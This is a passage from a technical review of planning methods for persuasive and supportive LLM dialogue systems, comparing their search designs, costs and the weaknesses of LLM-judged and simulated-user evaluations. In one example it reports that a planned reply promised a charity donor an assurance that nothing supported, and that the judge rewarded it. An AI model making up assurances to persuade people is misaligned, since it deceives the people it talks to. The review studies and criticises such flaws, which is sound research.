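In the second stage, the system holds new simulated conversations in which tree search chooses every act, and the critic scores the results. Training raises the probability of acts that led to more reward than the Q-network had estimated and lowers the probability of those that led to less. The improved model then supplies a better prior for the next searches. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go through a similar loop, and He, Liao and colleagues cite it as their inspiration.

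AlphaZero learned from how often its search had tried each available move, whereas DPDP learns only from the act the system finally played. He, Liao and colleagues suggest that using the discarded simulations could make training more efficient. This stage alone took between 3 and 15.5 hours per dataset. A more fundamental difference is that the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas in DPDP a language model decides whether a conversation has succeeded. He, Liao and colleagues found that this critic sometimes misjudged a patient's state and ended treatment too early. When this happens during training, the small model learns to produce conversations that end too early.

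### Ranking a short list

In *DialogXpert*, Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative to both planners that again drops search. They consider repeated rollouts too slow and argue that DPDP's gate can misjudge when a decision needs more thought. They also say that a small model that suggests acts generalises poorly to unfamiliar conversations, so DialogXpert uses a large model to suggest the acts and a small one to choose between them.

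On each turn, DialogXpert prompts the large model to identify the emotion the person is showing and adds the answer to a running record. This record lets the planner distinguish, for example, a seller who is becoming irritated from one who is still friendly. A second prompt includes the record, the conversation and the list of permitted acts. The large model answers in its own words, and a fixed rule matches each answer to an act on the list. A Q-network then scores the four most likely acts, and the system uses the highest-scoring one.

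The Q-network consists of BERT, a 2018 language model that stays unchanged, and three small trainable layers. It learns from simulated conversations by moving its score for an act towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the critic's reward for the turn and the second term is the discounted value of the best act on the next turn. If r is 0, γ is 0.9 and the best next act has a value of 0.8, the target is 0.72. As training continues, a good outcome at the end of a conversation raises the values of the acts that prepared for it. The network thus learns in advance some of what a tree search would work out during the conversation.

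A shortlist of four acts narrows the choice much more in some tasks than in others. The bargaining data have 11 acts and the emotional support data have eight, but the tutoring data have only five, so the shortlist leaves out just one. It's also unclear how often the Q-network chooses the act. Rakib and colleagues say their main results come from a policy that explores, meaning it picks an act at random, on 50% of turns. Exploration is normal during training, but if they left it on during testing, the network chose the act on only about half of the turns.

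### Playing every conversation to the end

*A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents NRPA-GD, which adapts nested rollout policy adaptation, an algorithm Christopher Rosin published in 2011. Unlike GDP-Zero, NRPA-GD scores only finished conversations and needs neither a prior nor a tree. It requires no training before the conversation.

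The planner keeps one weight w(a) for each dialogue act. It turns the weights into probabilities with

P(a) = e^w(a) / Σ e^w(a′),

and picks acts at random with these probabilities while a language model writes both sides. The rollout continues until it reaches the goal or a limit of ten turns. A success scores 1 minus 0.001 for each turn, so the best rollout is the shortest successful one.

After each rollout, NRPA-GD shifts the weights towards the best conversation so far. For each act a in that conversation, it makes the update

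w(a′) ← w(a′) − α P(a′) for every act a′, then w(a) ← w(a) + α,

where α controls the size of the step.

Suppose a tutor has five acts (question, hint, correction, confirmation and "other"), each with a weight of 0 and so a probability of 20%. The best rollout so far used a question, then a hint, then a confirmation. With α = 1, the update for the question subtracts 0.2 from every weight and adds 1 to the question's, giving 0.8 for the question and −0.2 for the rest. This update alone would raise the question's probability to 40% and lower the others to 15% each. After the updates for the hint and the confirmation, the three acts in the rollout each have a weight of 0.4 and a probability of 27%. The other two each have a weight of −0.6 and a probability of 10%. A second round of updates from the same rollout would lower those two to 6.5% each.

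The weights contain no information about the order of acts. In the example, a confirmation becomes as likely as a question on the first turn, before the student has offered anything to confirm. For a persuader, a rollout that ends with a donation makes "propose a donation" more likely from the opening message onwards. The planner stores the best conversation in its original order, so it can still return a sensible sequence, but its new rollouts don't use that order.

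Rosin's algorithm is also better suited to problems where a good sequence of moves works every time, such as routing and the puzzle Snake-in-the-Box, two uses that Wang, Zhang and colleagues mention. A simulated person may answer differently when the system repeats the same acts. If the person agrees one time in five whatever the system does, ten rollouts will include at least one success 89% of the time. NRPA-GD will then shift its weights towards the acts in that successful conversation, although they made no difference. Keeping the best of many rollouts makes NRPA-GD more vulnerable to this kind of luck, while GDP-Zero gets some protection from it by averaging over several simulated replies.

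The planner can nest one search inside another. At level 1, each iteration is a single rollout. At level 2, each iteration is a whole level-1 search, and the best conversation from that search shifts the weights of the outer one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give the number of iterations at each level as ten in the main text and the table of settings, but as five in a description in the appendix. With ten iterations, a level-1 search runs up to ten rollouts and a level-2 search up to 100. With five, the limits are five and 25. If each level has ten iterations and each rollout has ten turns of two messages each, level 2 could require 2,000 simulated messages for one decision, not counting the checks on whether the goal has been reached.

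Early stopping reduces this by letting a search end after three iterations without improvement, or once it finds a short enough conversation. On the persuasion data, Wang, Zhang and colleagues report run times, apparently for one reply, of 239 seconds (about four minutes) at level 1 and 1,039 seconds at level 2, compared with 636 seconds for GDP-Zero with 50 simulations. Level 2 takes about four times as long as level 1, which could mean that they used five iterations or that early stopping ended many of the inner searches.

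### Adding a portrait of the person

GDP-Zero's simulated user has no persona, so its search plans for a generic person. To address this, the same group added a user portrait to their search in *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-5 write descriptions based on the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness and openness, and a decision-making style. They created 300 simulated users for each task.

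For persuasion and bargaining, the simulated users also have ways of resisting. They can question the charity's credibility, argue back, name a cause they prefer, plead their own hardship, stall, or refuse. The language model receives this information when it writes the person's side of each rollout. The search can therefore favour different acts for a suspicious person than for a trusting one, without any change to the planner.

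UP-NRPA's algorithm takes a description of the user's personality as input and has no step for inferring it from the conversation. In a test, the researchers wrote the description and can give it to the planner. With a stranger, the system would have to guess the personality from a few messages or get the information elsewhere, and if the description were wrong, the planner would choose its replies for the wrong person.

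UP-NRPA also slightly changes the weight update, at least as printed. It recalculates the probabilities after each act in the best conversation, whereas NRPA-GD's pseudocode uses the old probabilities throughout. In the tutoring example, the confirmation would end with a probability of 31%, the hint 25% and the question 21%. The acts that came last in the best conversation gain the most, even though the new weights apply from the first turn, which makes the loss of order somewhat worse.

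The search takes less computation than the larger version of NRPA-GD. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare 20 iterations at level 1, which means at most 20 rollouts, with five iterations at level 2, which means at most 25. The two settings therefore use about the same amount of simulation and differ mainly in how often the planner adjusts its weights.

### Search guided by an operating procedure

In some tasks, a planner that is free to choose any act can do damage. For example, a bank's assistant must verify a customer's identity before activating a credit card. *ChatSOP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) guides tree search with a standard operating procedure, a map of the steps in a task and the customer responses that lead from one to the next.

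The system creates this map before the conversation starts. A developer supplies the goal, relevant information, the assistant's possible acts and the customer's possible states, such as "indecisive". A language model then predicts which steps connect. Li and colleagues tried asking the model for the connections directly, asking it to explain each step first, and fine-tuning models on procedures that people had checked. The maps aren't fully reliable. The best model scored 77 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong paths.

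During the conversation, ChatSOP uses the map to limit which acts its search explores. It looks at the nearby part of the procedure, including steps up to two levels ahead, and prompts the language model for candidate acts. It selects branches using only value and visit counts, with no numerical prior, then simulates what might follow.

Li and colleagues intend the value to combine two things: whether the act makes sense at this point, which a language model judges with repeated yes-or-no answers, and whether the task is complete. The printed formula is

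Q = λ · (L + (1 − λ) · T),

where L is the first score and T the second. They set λ to 1, which removes T completely. If the software follows the formula, the search prefers acts that a language model considers sensible and gives no extra credit for finishing the task.

ChatSOP treats the procedure as a guide and can depart from it. In one example, a customer invited to an event at a golf club says that he'll think about it. A baseline that follows the procedure without searching says goodbye, but ChatSOP chooses an act outside the procedure, suggesting that the event could help him meet valuable clients and asking what concerns he still has. Li and colleagues allow this deliberately because they want the system to persuade as well as follow steps. It also allows mistakes on important steps. Even with GPT-4o, about 9% of the acts that should have followed the procedure didn't match the reference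 conversations.

With the Llama 3 70B model, each turn took 19.5 seconds and used about 21,700 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The baseline without search took 2.6 seconds and used about an eighth as many tokens.

### Searching without writing any words

All the searches so far are slow because a language model has to write every message in every imagined conversation. *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) removes this step. Its planner, SCOPE, represents each conversation as an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and searches through these embeddings instead of text.

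SCOPE chooses between complete replies rather than dialogue acts. On each turn, a language model writes several candidates. SCOPE represents each candidate a by the change it makes to the conversation's embedding, f(s + a) − f(s), where s is the conversation so far and f(s) is its embedding. One trained network predicts how the person's answer will change the embedding, and another predicts what the system might say next, also as a change in the embedding. Repeating these two predictions simulates the rest of the conversation without generating any text.

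People can answer the same message in different ways, so SCOPE needs a range of possible next points. One version uses several networks that started training from different random values, and another predicts a probability distribution. A reward model F then scores the points. The reward for a turn is the change in that score,

r ≈ F(s′) − F(s),

where s is the embedding before the turn and s′ the embedding after it. Tree search uses these rewards to decide which candidate to send.

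The search makes no further calls to a language model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it ran for one to three seconds, and simulating each continuation was 92 times faster than having a language model write one. Looking more than four turns ahead made little further difference.

SCOPE bases its predictions of how people will reply on real conversations. Chen and colleagues trained its networks on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, whereas the other planners rely on a language model to simulate what people might write. However, the people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were mostly using a chatbot for their own purposes, so their replies may not be a good guide to how someone answers a request for money.

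Searching embeddings is faster than searching text but loses some precision. Chen and colleagues prove that the two would give the same answer if every conversation had a unique embedding and the networks predicted rewards and transitions perfectly, but they acknowledge that real systems don't meet these conditions. They also found that a network could predict the next embedding well and still get that embedding's harmfulness score wrong, so they had to train it to match the score directly. Developers can't find such errors simply by reading the imagined conversation.

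These experiments rewarded the length of the person's replies, as a rough measure of engagement, and the harmlessness of the conversation. SCOPE would need a different reward model to seek donations, and PersuasionForGood has only 1,017 conversations to train one on.

### The designs compared

The figures below show the resources each planner uses for one reply to a real person, excluding training. They aren't directly comparable because the researchers measured different things on different models, most of them from 2023 and 2024.

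| Planner | What it searches during the conversation | Source of the prior or candidates | Source of the value | Trained parts | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP-Zero | Tree of act sequences | Prompted language model | Prompted critic | None | 268–298 completions with ten simulations |
| PPDPP | Nothing | Small trained model | None during the conversation; prompted critic in training | Small model | 1 call |
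| DPDP | Tree of act sequences, only when the top two acts are close | Small trained model | Prompted critic | Small model with two outputs | 1 call without search, up to 30 with it |
| DialogXpert | Nothing; it ranks four acts | Prompted language model | Q-network | Three layers of the Q-network | At least 3 calls |
| NRPA-GD | Complete conversations, without a tree | Act weights that change during the search | Outcome of the finished rollout | None | Up to 5 or 10 rollouts at level 1, 25 or 100 at level 2 |
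| UP-NRPA | Complete conversations with a user portrait | Act weights that change during the search | Outcome of the finished rollout | None | Up to 20 rollouts at level 1, 25 at level 2 |
| ChatSOP | Tree of acts near the current step of a procedure | Procedure and prompted language model | Prompted judgement of whether the act makes sense | Procedure predictor, in one version | About 21,700 tokens and 19.5 seconds |
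| SCOPE | Tree of embeddings | Language model for the first reply, trained network after that | Reward model | Networks that predict replies and rewards | Several candidate replies, plus 1–3 seconds of search |

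## Comparisons judged by a language model

GDP-Zero takes about 36 seconds to reply when it runs ten simulations, so its messages should be noticeably better than the ones a language model writes immediately. The easiest way to check is a static evaluation, in which both methods write single replies to the same recorded conversations and nobody answers them. A language model, given a second prompt, then judges which of the two replies is more persuasive.

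Yu and colleagues tested GDP-Zero on 154 turns from the first 20 labelled conversations in PersuasionForGood. For each turn, the April 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote one reply with GDP-Zero's search and one without it. Yu and colleagues then gave the same model a description of the charity, the conversation so far and both replies, and asked which reply could better help convince the persuadee to donate. The model could choose either reply or answer "can't tell". They sampled five answers for each pair and took the majority.

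In one of these conversations, the persuadee asks what the charity does for children and adds that they don't like donating "just for promotion". Plain ChatGPT lists services such as education and healthcare but doesn't address the worry about promotion. GDP-Zero also lists services, then promises that the donation would go directly to these programs rather than to promotion. Its reply is also longer, at 53 words against 38, and nothing in the background information given to ChatGPT supports the promise. The judge is asked only what would persuade, so a reply can benefit from an assurance that the model made up.

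### Win rates against plain ChatGPT

The table gives the share of comparisons that GDP-Zero won. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation over three runs.

| Simulations | Versions of each exchange (k) | Starting value (Q₀) | Time per reply | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 18 s | 50.65% ± 3.31 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 36 s | 50.86% ± 1.10 |
| 20 | 3 | 0 | 75 s | 53.24% ± 1.91 |
| 50 | 3 | 0 | 740 s | 59.32% ± 1.84 |
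| 10 | 1 | 0 | 16 s | 49.57% ± 2.01 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 29 s | 51.30% ± 1.59 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.25 | 36 s | 57.79% ± 2.95 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.50 | 36 s | 53.03% ± 2.00 |

With five or ten simulations and a starting value of 0, the search makes no visible difference. It wins 59% of comparisons at 50 simulations, but each reply then takes more than 12 minutes. That is ten times as long as with 20 simulations, possibly because OpenAI limited the rate of requests.

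Raising the starting value, Q₀, to 0.25 achieves almost as much with ten simulations and no extra time. A higher Q₀ makes the search more likely to try new acts, which could matter a great deal when it has so few simulations. However, raising it further to 0.5 brings the win rate back to 53%, which suggests that either the optimum is narrow or the gain at 0.25 was luck. Yu and colleagues chose 0.25 for their study with crowdworkers.

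### Comparisons with the human replies

Yu and colleagues also compared replies from plain ChatGPT and GDP-Zero with the ones human persuaders had sent. Plain ChatGPT won 88.84% of the time. GDP-Zero won 87.22% with 5 simulations, 90.69% with 10, 88.86% with 20 and 89.82% with 50.

This comparison leaves almost no room for search to improve the score. Plain ChatGPT loses to the human reply on only about 17 of the 154 turns, and a better reply on any other turn adds nothing. The human replies are also easy to beat for reasons unrelated to planning, since ChatGPT writes polished prose and a ChatGPT judge may favour text like its own.

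Yu and colleagues used the same comparison in their ablations, which removed one part of the planner at a time. They ran these tests with 20 simulations on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model for writing code. They kept only the first three sentences of ChatGPT's replies, which tend to be long.

| Version | Win rate against human replies, Codex | Win rate against human replies, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
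| No search | 38.09% | 87.21% |
| Full GDP-Zero | 45.46% | 91.13% |
| Closed-loop search instead of open-loop | 39.16% | 88.09% |
| Without response selection | 40.80% | 91.03% |

Codex is the more informative case because its scores are far below the maximum. Switching to closed-loop search, which keeps a single version of each imagined exchange, removes 6.3 of the 7.4 points that search had added. Removing response selection, the step that picks the best-scoring wording from the cache, lowers the score by 4.7 points. With ChatGPT, removing response selection lowers it by only 0.1 of a point. Yu and colleagues conclude that open-loop search contributes most, and the results for both models support this. The earlier table offers little support, because at ten simulations, keeping three versions of each exchange instead of one raised the win rate by only 1.3 points.

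Shortening ChatGPT's replies also changed the result. At 20 simulations, planned and unplanned replies scored nearly the same when the judge received them in full (88.86% and 88.84%), but their scores differed by almost four percentage points when it received only three sentences.

### The same test with a newer model

In 2025 Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on the same 20 conversations and added NRPA-GD, their planner that simulates every conversation to the end. According to their main text, GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies and GPT-3.5-turbo judged them, but the caption to their results names ChatGPT for both. They also ran a version on emotional support conversations from ESConv, asking the judge which reply would better help the patient.

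| Planner | Win rate, PersuasionForGood | Time | Win rate, ESConv | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP-Zero, 50 simulations | 58.66% ± 2.73 | 636 s | 52.00% ± 0.52 | 431 s |
| NRPA-GD, level 1 | 68.61% ± 1.84 | 239 s | 63.40% ± 0.52 | 287 s |
| NRPA-GD, level 2 | 77.49% ± 2.25 | 1,039 s | 74.50% ± 2.26 | 1,033 s |

GDP-Zero's result is almost the same as in 2023, but NRPA-GD does much better. The label "vs. ChatGPT" might mean that the unplanned replies came from an older ChatGPT. If so, the newer generator used with both planners could explain part of every win rate, but not NRPA-GD's lead of 10 to 19 points over GDP-Zero.

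Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't report how long each planner's replies were, so some of that gap could come from length. They acknowledge bias in language-model judges and asked three human annotators to compare conversations. The annotators compared only the two levels of NRPA-GD with each other, not with plain prompting or GDP-Zero.

### How much could be chance

The ± figures make the results look more certain than they are. Yu and colleagues got them by repeating the test on the same 154 turns, so they measure the variation in ChatGPT's replies and verdicts. They don't show how much the win rate would change with a different set of 20 conversations.

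For a win rate p over n turns, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n). For the best result this is

√(0.5932 × 0.4068 / 154) = 0.040,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or 7.8 percentage points. That compares with a reported spread of 1.84. The interval runs from about 52% to 67%, so the search probably helped, but the data fit a negligible advantage nearly as well as a large one. Averaging three runs narrows the margin by perhaps half a point.

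This calculation treats the turns as independent, but each conversation supplies between seven and eight on average. If one persuadee keeps asking where the money goes, the same kind of reply may win several times in a row. If turns in the same conversation have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + 6.7ρ. Even a ρ of 0.1 widens the margin to nearly 10 points and lowers the bottom of the interval to about 50%.

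Yu and colleagues also tried eight settings on these turns. Even if none had a real advantage and their errors were independent, the best would score about 56% on average. The steady rise from five to 50 simulations is stronger evidence than any single figure, because chance alone would put four settings in that order only once in 24 times. But the first two settings are practically tied.

The samples are even smaller when Yu and colleagues divide the turns by the persuadee's mood. With ten simulations and a starting value of 0.25, planned replies won 70.59% of the time after a negative reaction and 59.26% after a positive one. Yu and colleagues infer that looking ahead helps most with reluctant people, perhaps because it covers more of their concerns. The smallest counts that produce these percentages are 12 out of 17 and 16 out of 27. Even with twice as many turns in each group, an 11-point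 difference could easily be chance.

Chance can't explain the strongest result from 2025, 77.49%, which has a margin of error of 6.6 points, or about 8.5 with the same allowance for clustering. GDP-Zero scored about 59% in both of its tests, but this offers limited reassurance because both used the same 20 conversations, and any peculiarity of those conversations would affect both scores.

### What the judge rewards

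ChatGPT is strongly biased toward the first option it reads. When Yu and colleagues gave it two identical replies, it chose option A in 147 of 154 turns (95.45%), although it could have answered "can't tell". Taking the majority of five answers doesn't help, since all five share this bias.

Yu and colleagues therefore swapped the options at random. This keeps the bias from favouring either system on average, but each verdict based on position is then random and pulls the win rate towards 50%. If the judge had chosen by position in half the pairs, a win rate of 59% would mean that planned replies won almost 69% of the others. The bias may therefore have hidden part of a real advantage. A better remedy is to show the judge every pair in both orders, as Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) did with pairs of written arguments in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*.

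The judge also tended to prefer longer replies. At 20 simulations, the correlation between a reply's word count and ChatGPT's preference was 0.29, so length accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in its verdicts. Yu and colleagues question whether this is a flaw, because a well-made logical appeal takes more words and may persuade better. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) gives them some support. It found that length was the strongest positive predictor of whether an argument on Reddit changed a real reader's mind, and of whether language models expected it to. People who post opinions on Reddit have asked for arguments, though, and someone chatting about a charity may not want a long reply. The ablation on shortened replies suggests that GDP-Zero doesn't win by length alone.

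A harder problem is that ChatGPT was both the critic inside the search and the judge in the 2023 test, so a win may mainly show that its judgments in the two roles are consistent. The 2025 test reduces this problem if a different model did the judging, but both models came from OpenAI and may judge persuasiveness in similar ways.

Yu and colleagues defend using ChatGPT as the judge by citing studies in which it outperformed crowdworkers at labelling and evaluating text. They also concede that it might favour its own writing and lack a robust standard of persuasiveness, so they ran a separate study in which crowdworkers talked to the chatbots. Labelling mostly requires understanding the text, so skill at it is only partial reassurance that ChatGPT can judge how people would respond to a persuasive message.

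Judging one reply at a time may also underrate planners. A question that sets up a good appeal two turns later can seem weaker than an immediate appeal, even if it would lead to more donations.

### Whether model judges can predict persuasion

Language models are fairly good at predicting which text people will call persuasive. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared GPT-4o's choices with 211 human verdicts on pairs of written justifications and found 77% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. *MA²P* (2026) describes a test closer to Yu and colleagues' design. GPT-4o-mini and two computer science students compared a new persuasion system's replies with those of a baseline, and both the model and the students preferred the new system. Weighted kappa was 0.549.

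These people rated persuasion as observers, and a reader can admire an argument without changing their mind. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a review of automated tests, which found that methods for scoring arguments agreed strongly with human judgements but methods for measuring changes in belief or behaviour had mixed results. In their own experiment, they ranked 15 language models with nine such tests. The rankings agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.25 among the eight reliable tests, so a planner that beats others on one automated test may not do so on another.

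Chen, Chen and Li compared language models' judgments with actual changes of mind. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models read the replies one at a time as if they were the poster and said whether their view had changed. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini, the generator in the 2025 planner test, to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. When the models judged as outside observers, which is closer to the judge's role in a static evaluation, all eight missed more of the successful arguments than they had as the poster.

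The models' judgments also agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters', so replacing one judge with another may not help much. The models underrated purely emotional arguments, which persuaded posters 42% of the time but the models only 24% of the time on average. Only about 1% of the replies (roughly 60) were purely emotional, so the size of this gap is uncertain. If the gap also exists in charity conversations, a model judge would undervalue a planner that relies on emotional appeals.

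This test is harder than a static evaluation in one way, because comparing two replies side by side is probably easier than judging each alone. Part of the error must also come from the posters, since nobody can reliably predict what will change a stranger's mind.

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result, using DeepSeek-v3.2 to score real conversations from the same forum. A conversation that had changed the poster's mind would score higher than one that had not in 96% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. But the judge could apparently read the poster's last message, in which people often say whether they have been convinced. When Han and colleagues replaced that message with one from a simulated poster, the figure fell to 67% if the simulated poster had a persona and 60.5% if it did not. Some of that drop reflects errors by the simulated poster as well as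 the judge. In the planners' static evaluations, the judge has no reply to read.

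## Success rates in simulated conversations

In self-play evaluation, a simulated user answers the system's replies, which go unanswered in a static evaluation. Deng and colleagues built a version that they used to test PPDPP in 2023, and the DPDP and NRPA-GD papers later adopted it.

Each test follows the same procedure as PPDPP's training. Two prompted models play the system and the user in a recorded case, such as one about a person who fears losing their job after an email about cost cuts. They continue until the average of the critic's ten answers reaches a threshold or eight turns have passed. The critic checks whether the patient's issue has been solved in emotional support, whether the student has translated the whole phrase in tutoring, and whether the two sides have a deal, and at what price, in bargaining.

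Deng and colleagues used the same model, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, in all three roles. PPDPP had also trained against this simulated user and critic, and DPDP's search goes further by querying them while it chooses its next action. Both planners therefore have an advantage over a plainly prompted model, which neither trains against the user and critic used to test it nor queries them during the test.

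The simulated people are also unusually predictable. Deng and colleagues ran both speakers at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same text each time it receives the same prompt, and He, Liao and colleagues used the same prompts and temperatures. If DPDP's search also runs at temperature 0, the reply it generates for a possible message will usually match the one the simulated person gives when the message is sent, a preview that is impossible with a real person.

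### Results on the three tasks

The table gives the success rate and the average number of turns for each task. Bargaining also has the sale-to-list ratio.

| Planner and year | Language model | Emotional support (ESConv) | Tutoring (CIMA) | Bargaining (CraigslistBargain) | Sale-to-list ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 76.9%, 5.10 turns | 69.0%, 3.89 turns | 38.3%, 6.47 turns | 0.16 |
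| PPDPP, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 84.6%, 4.56 | 84.1%, 3.03 | 61.2%, 5.62 | 0.34 |
| DPDP without search, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 90.0%, 3.61 | 94.7%, 2.24 | 74.5%, 5.03 | 0.41 |
| DPDP with search on every turn, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 99.2%, 2.13 | 97.3%, 2.49 | 97.3%, 2.78 | 0.27 |
| NRPA-GD level 1, 2025 | GPT-3.5 | 100%, 3.85 | 100%, 1.08 | 100%, 3.11 | 0.64 |
| NRPA-GD level 2, 2025 | GPT-3.5 | 100%, 3.65 | 100%, 1.03 | 100%, 2.61 | 0.52 |
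| NRPA-GD level 2, 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | 100%, 4.17 | 100%, 1.76 | 100%, 2.72 | 0.64 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues published NRPA-GD in a conference volume in March 2026, but all these results come from models from 2023 and 2024. The later papers reprint the earlier rows instead of running those planners again, so a change in GPT-3.5 or the test software between 2023 and 2025 could account for part of the difference between rows.

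### Emotional support in two turns

DPDP solved the patient's problem in 129 of 130 cases when it searched on every turn, taking an average of 2.13 turns. He, Liao and colleagues call that average clearly unrealistic because two turns are unlikely to resolve anyone's problem. They attribute it to the critic's tendency to end treatment too early, and say PPDPP has a similar flaw.

In two printed transcripts of the job-loss case, the critic counts the problem as solved while the patient is still asking for help. PPDPP's therapist acknowledges the patient's distress, calls the fear normal and promises that they will face it together, but never suggests a way of coping. The conversation ends as a success after three turns, when the patient replies, "I'm ready to work on finding ways to cope". DPDP without search does give advice, including exercise and deep breathing. Its conversation ends after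 five turns, when the patient asks to talk about other careers in case they lose their job.

The simulated patient makes such endings likely. Its prompt specifies an emotion, a type of problem, and a length of one short sentence per turn. It doesn't specify how hard the patient is to comfort, so a polite model can thank the therapist after the first kind remark.

A planner gains less from one generous score when the test scores several qualities separately. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) rates the supporter from 0 to 4 on qualities including empathy, the usefulness of suggestions and skill at emotional support.

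### Tutoring in a single message

NRPA-GD's level 2 search took an average of 1.03 turns on CIMA's 113 test cases, so at most four students needed a second message from the tutor. The others produced a fully correct Italian phrase after the first message.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of prompt as the earlier planners, and it forbids the tutor to give the answer. The student is a language model that can already translate "in front of the blue tree" but is told to act as if it can't. A real beginner who was reminded that Italian adjectives follow the noun would still not know the words for "tree" and "blue", but the simulated student can give the full translation after that hint because the model already knows them. The critic then checks whether the student's Italian is correct. It isn't asked whether the tutor gave the answer away or whether the student could translate the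 next phrase alone.

The search also favours short successful rollouts and can stop early once it finds one. The paper leaves unclear whether the reported conversation is this winning rollout or a new one that follows the same plan. If it is the winning rollout, a perfect score requires very little planning. Plain prompting succeeded in 69% of cases, so with five independent attempts at a case of average difficulty, the chance of at least one success would be

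1 − 0.31⁵ = 0.997.

The true figure would be lower because some cases are harder than average, but a tutor that tried several times and kept its best attempt would still come close to 100%. Replaying the plan in a new conversation may change little, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues also kept the earlier temperature settings, and the student would probably repeat its answer.

The results for smaller models strengthen this doubt. With Qwen3-0.6B, the level 2 search reached 100% on CIMA in 1.08 turns, faster than with GPT-4o-mini. Wang, Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that good planning can make up for a small model. But changing the model also changed the simulated student, and they don't name the model that judged the translations. Deng and colleagues found that two models with 13 billion parameters couldn't judge the Italian in CIMA reliably, so Qwen3-0.6B would be a poor judge.

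Success rates in persuasion also depend on which model plays the other person, so they are hard to interpret if that model isn't named. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 99% to 100% of the time when a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model played the person being persuaded. When GPT-5 played that person, success rates ranged from roughly 40% to 90% across the various persuaders and strategies.

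### More deals at worse prices

In bargaining, DPDP's search raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 74% to 97%, but the sale-to-list ratio fell from 0.41 to 0.27. Failed negotiations count as 0 in this ratio, so dividing it by the deal rate gives the average for completed deals alone. That average fell from 0.55 (0.4108 / 0.7447) without search to 0.28 (0.2728 / 0.9734) with search on every turn.

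| Share of turns with search | Deals | Average turns | Sale-to-list ratio, all negotiations | Ratio per completed deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.5% | 5.03 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 22.3% | 83.0% | 3.69 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 51.4% | 94.7% | 2.77 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 60.3% | 96.8% | 2.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 97.3% | 2.78 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

If a seller wants $100 and the buyer hopes to pay $70, a ratio of 0.55 means a price of about $83, and 0.28 means about $92.

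The additional deals could explain only part of the fall in the average. With search, the buyer closed 183 of the 188 negotiations, 43 more than the 140 closed without it, and the sellers in those 43 may have been more stubborn. But if the original 140 deals had kept their average of 0.55, the other 43 would need an average of about −0.60 to bring the total down that far, which in the example means paying $118 for something listed at $100. Search must also have led the buyer to pay more in negotiations that would have closed anyway.

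He, Liao and colleagues suggest two reasons. The search has no training and ends the negotiation once the benefit passes a set threshold, while the small model has learned from the more profitable conversations that the search produced. NRPA-GD's results count against this explanation. It also has no training and stops when the two sides agree, yet it closed every deal at a ratio of 0.52 or 0.64. Its reward, as printed, doesn't include the price. DPDP's search, by contrast, used the trained model's prior as a guide.

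Faster deals alone don't explain the result either. With GPT-3.5, NRPA-GD's level 2 search closed deals half a turn sooner than level 1 and got worse prices. With GPT-4o-mini, level 2 closed them more than a turn sooner, but the ratio rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.64.

The more likely cause is that DPDP scores negotiations before they finish. Its search, like GDP-Zero's, simulates an exchange and then uses the critic to score the conversation so far. If the buyer accepts the seller's current offer, the critic scores a deal at that price, but if the buyer holds out, it scores a conversation with no deal, even when the seller is about to come down by another $10. The search therefore overvalues accepting. NRPA-GD avoids this because it simulates each negotiation to the end. The table is consistent with this explanation, since a single early acceptance ends a negotiation, and searching on only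 22% of turns produced two thirds of the fall in the ratio per deal, but He, Liao and colleagues didn't test it.

Training against the simulated seller had the opposite effect on PPDPP. When it had only learned to imitate human buyers, it reached a deal in 66% of conversations, with a ratio of 0.34 per deal. After the training, the deal rate fell to 61% and the ratio rose to 0.55. Deng and colleagues expected this, since a buyer who pushes harder on price will lose some sellers.

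### Lucky scores and flawed critics

A planner that chooses the act with the best estimated value will tend to choose one whose estimate is too high. Suppose all seven of GDP-Zero's acts are equally good, with a true value of 0.3, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of seven such errors is on average 1.35 standard deviations above zero:

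E[max(ε₁, …, ε₇)] = 1.35 × 0.2 = 0.27.

The winning act therefore appears to be worth 0.57, even though choosing it gained nothing. With the 11 acts used in bargaining, the excess would be 0.32. If the noise came only from the critic's ten answers, using forty answers instead would halve the noise.

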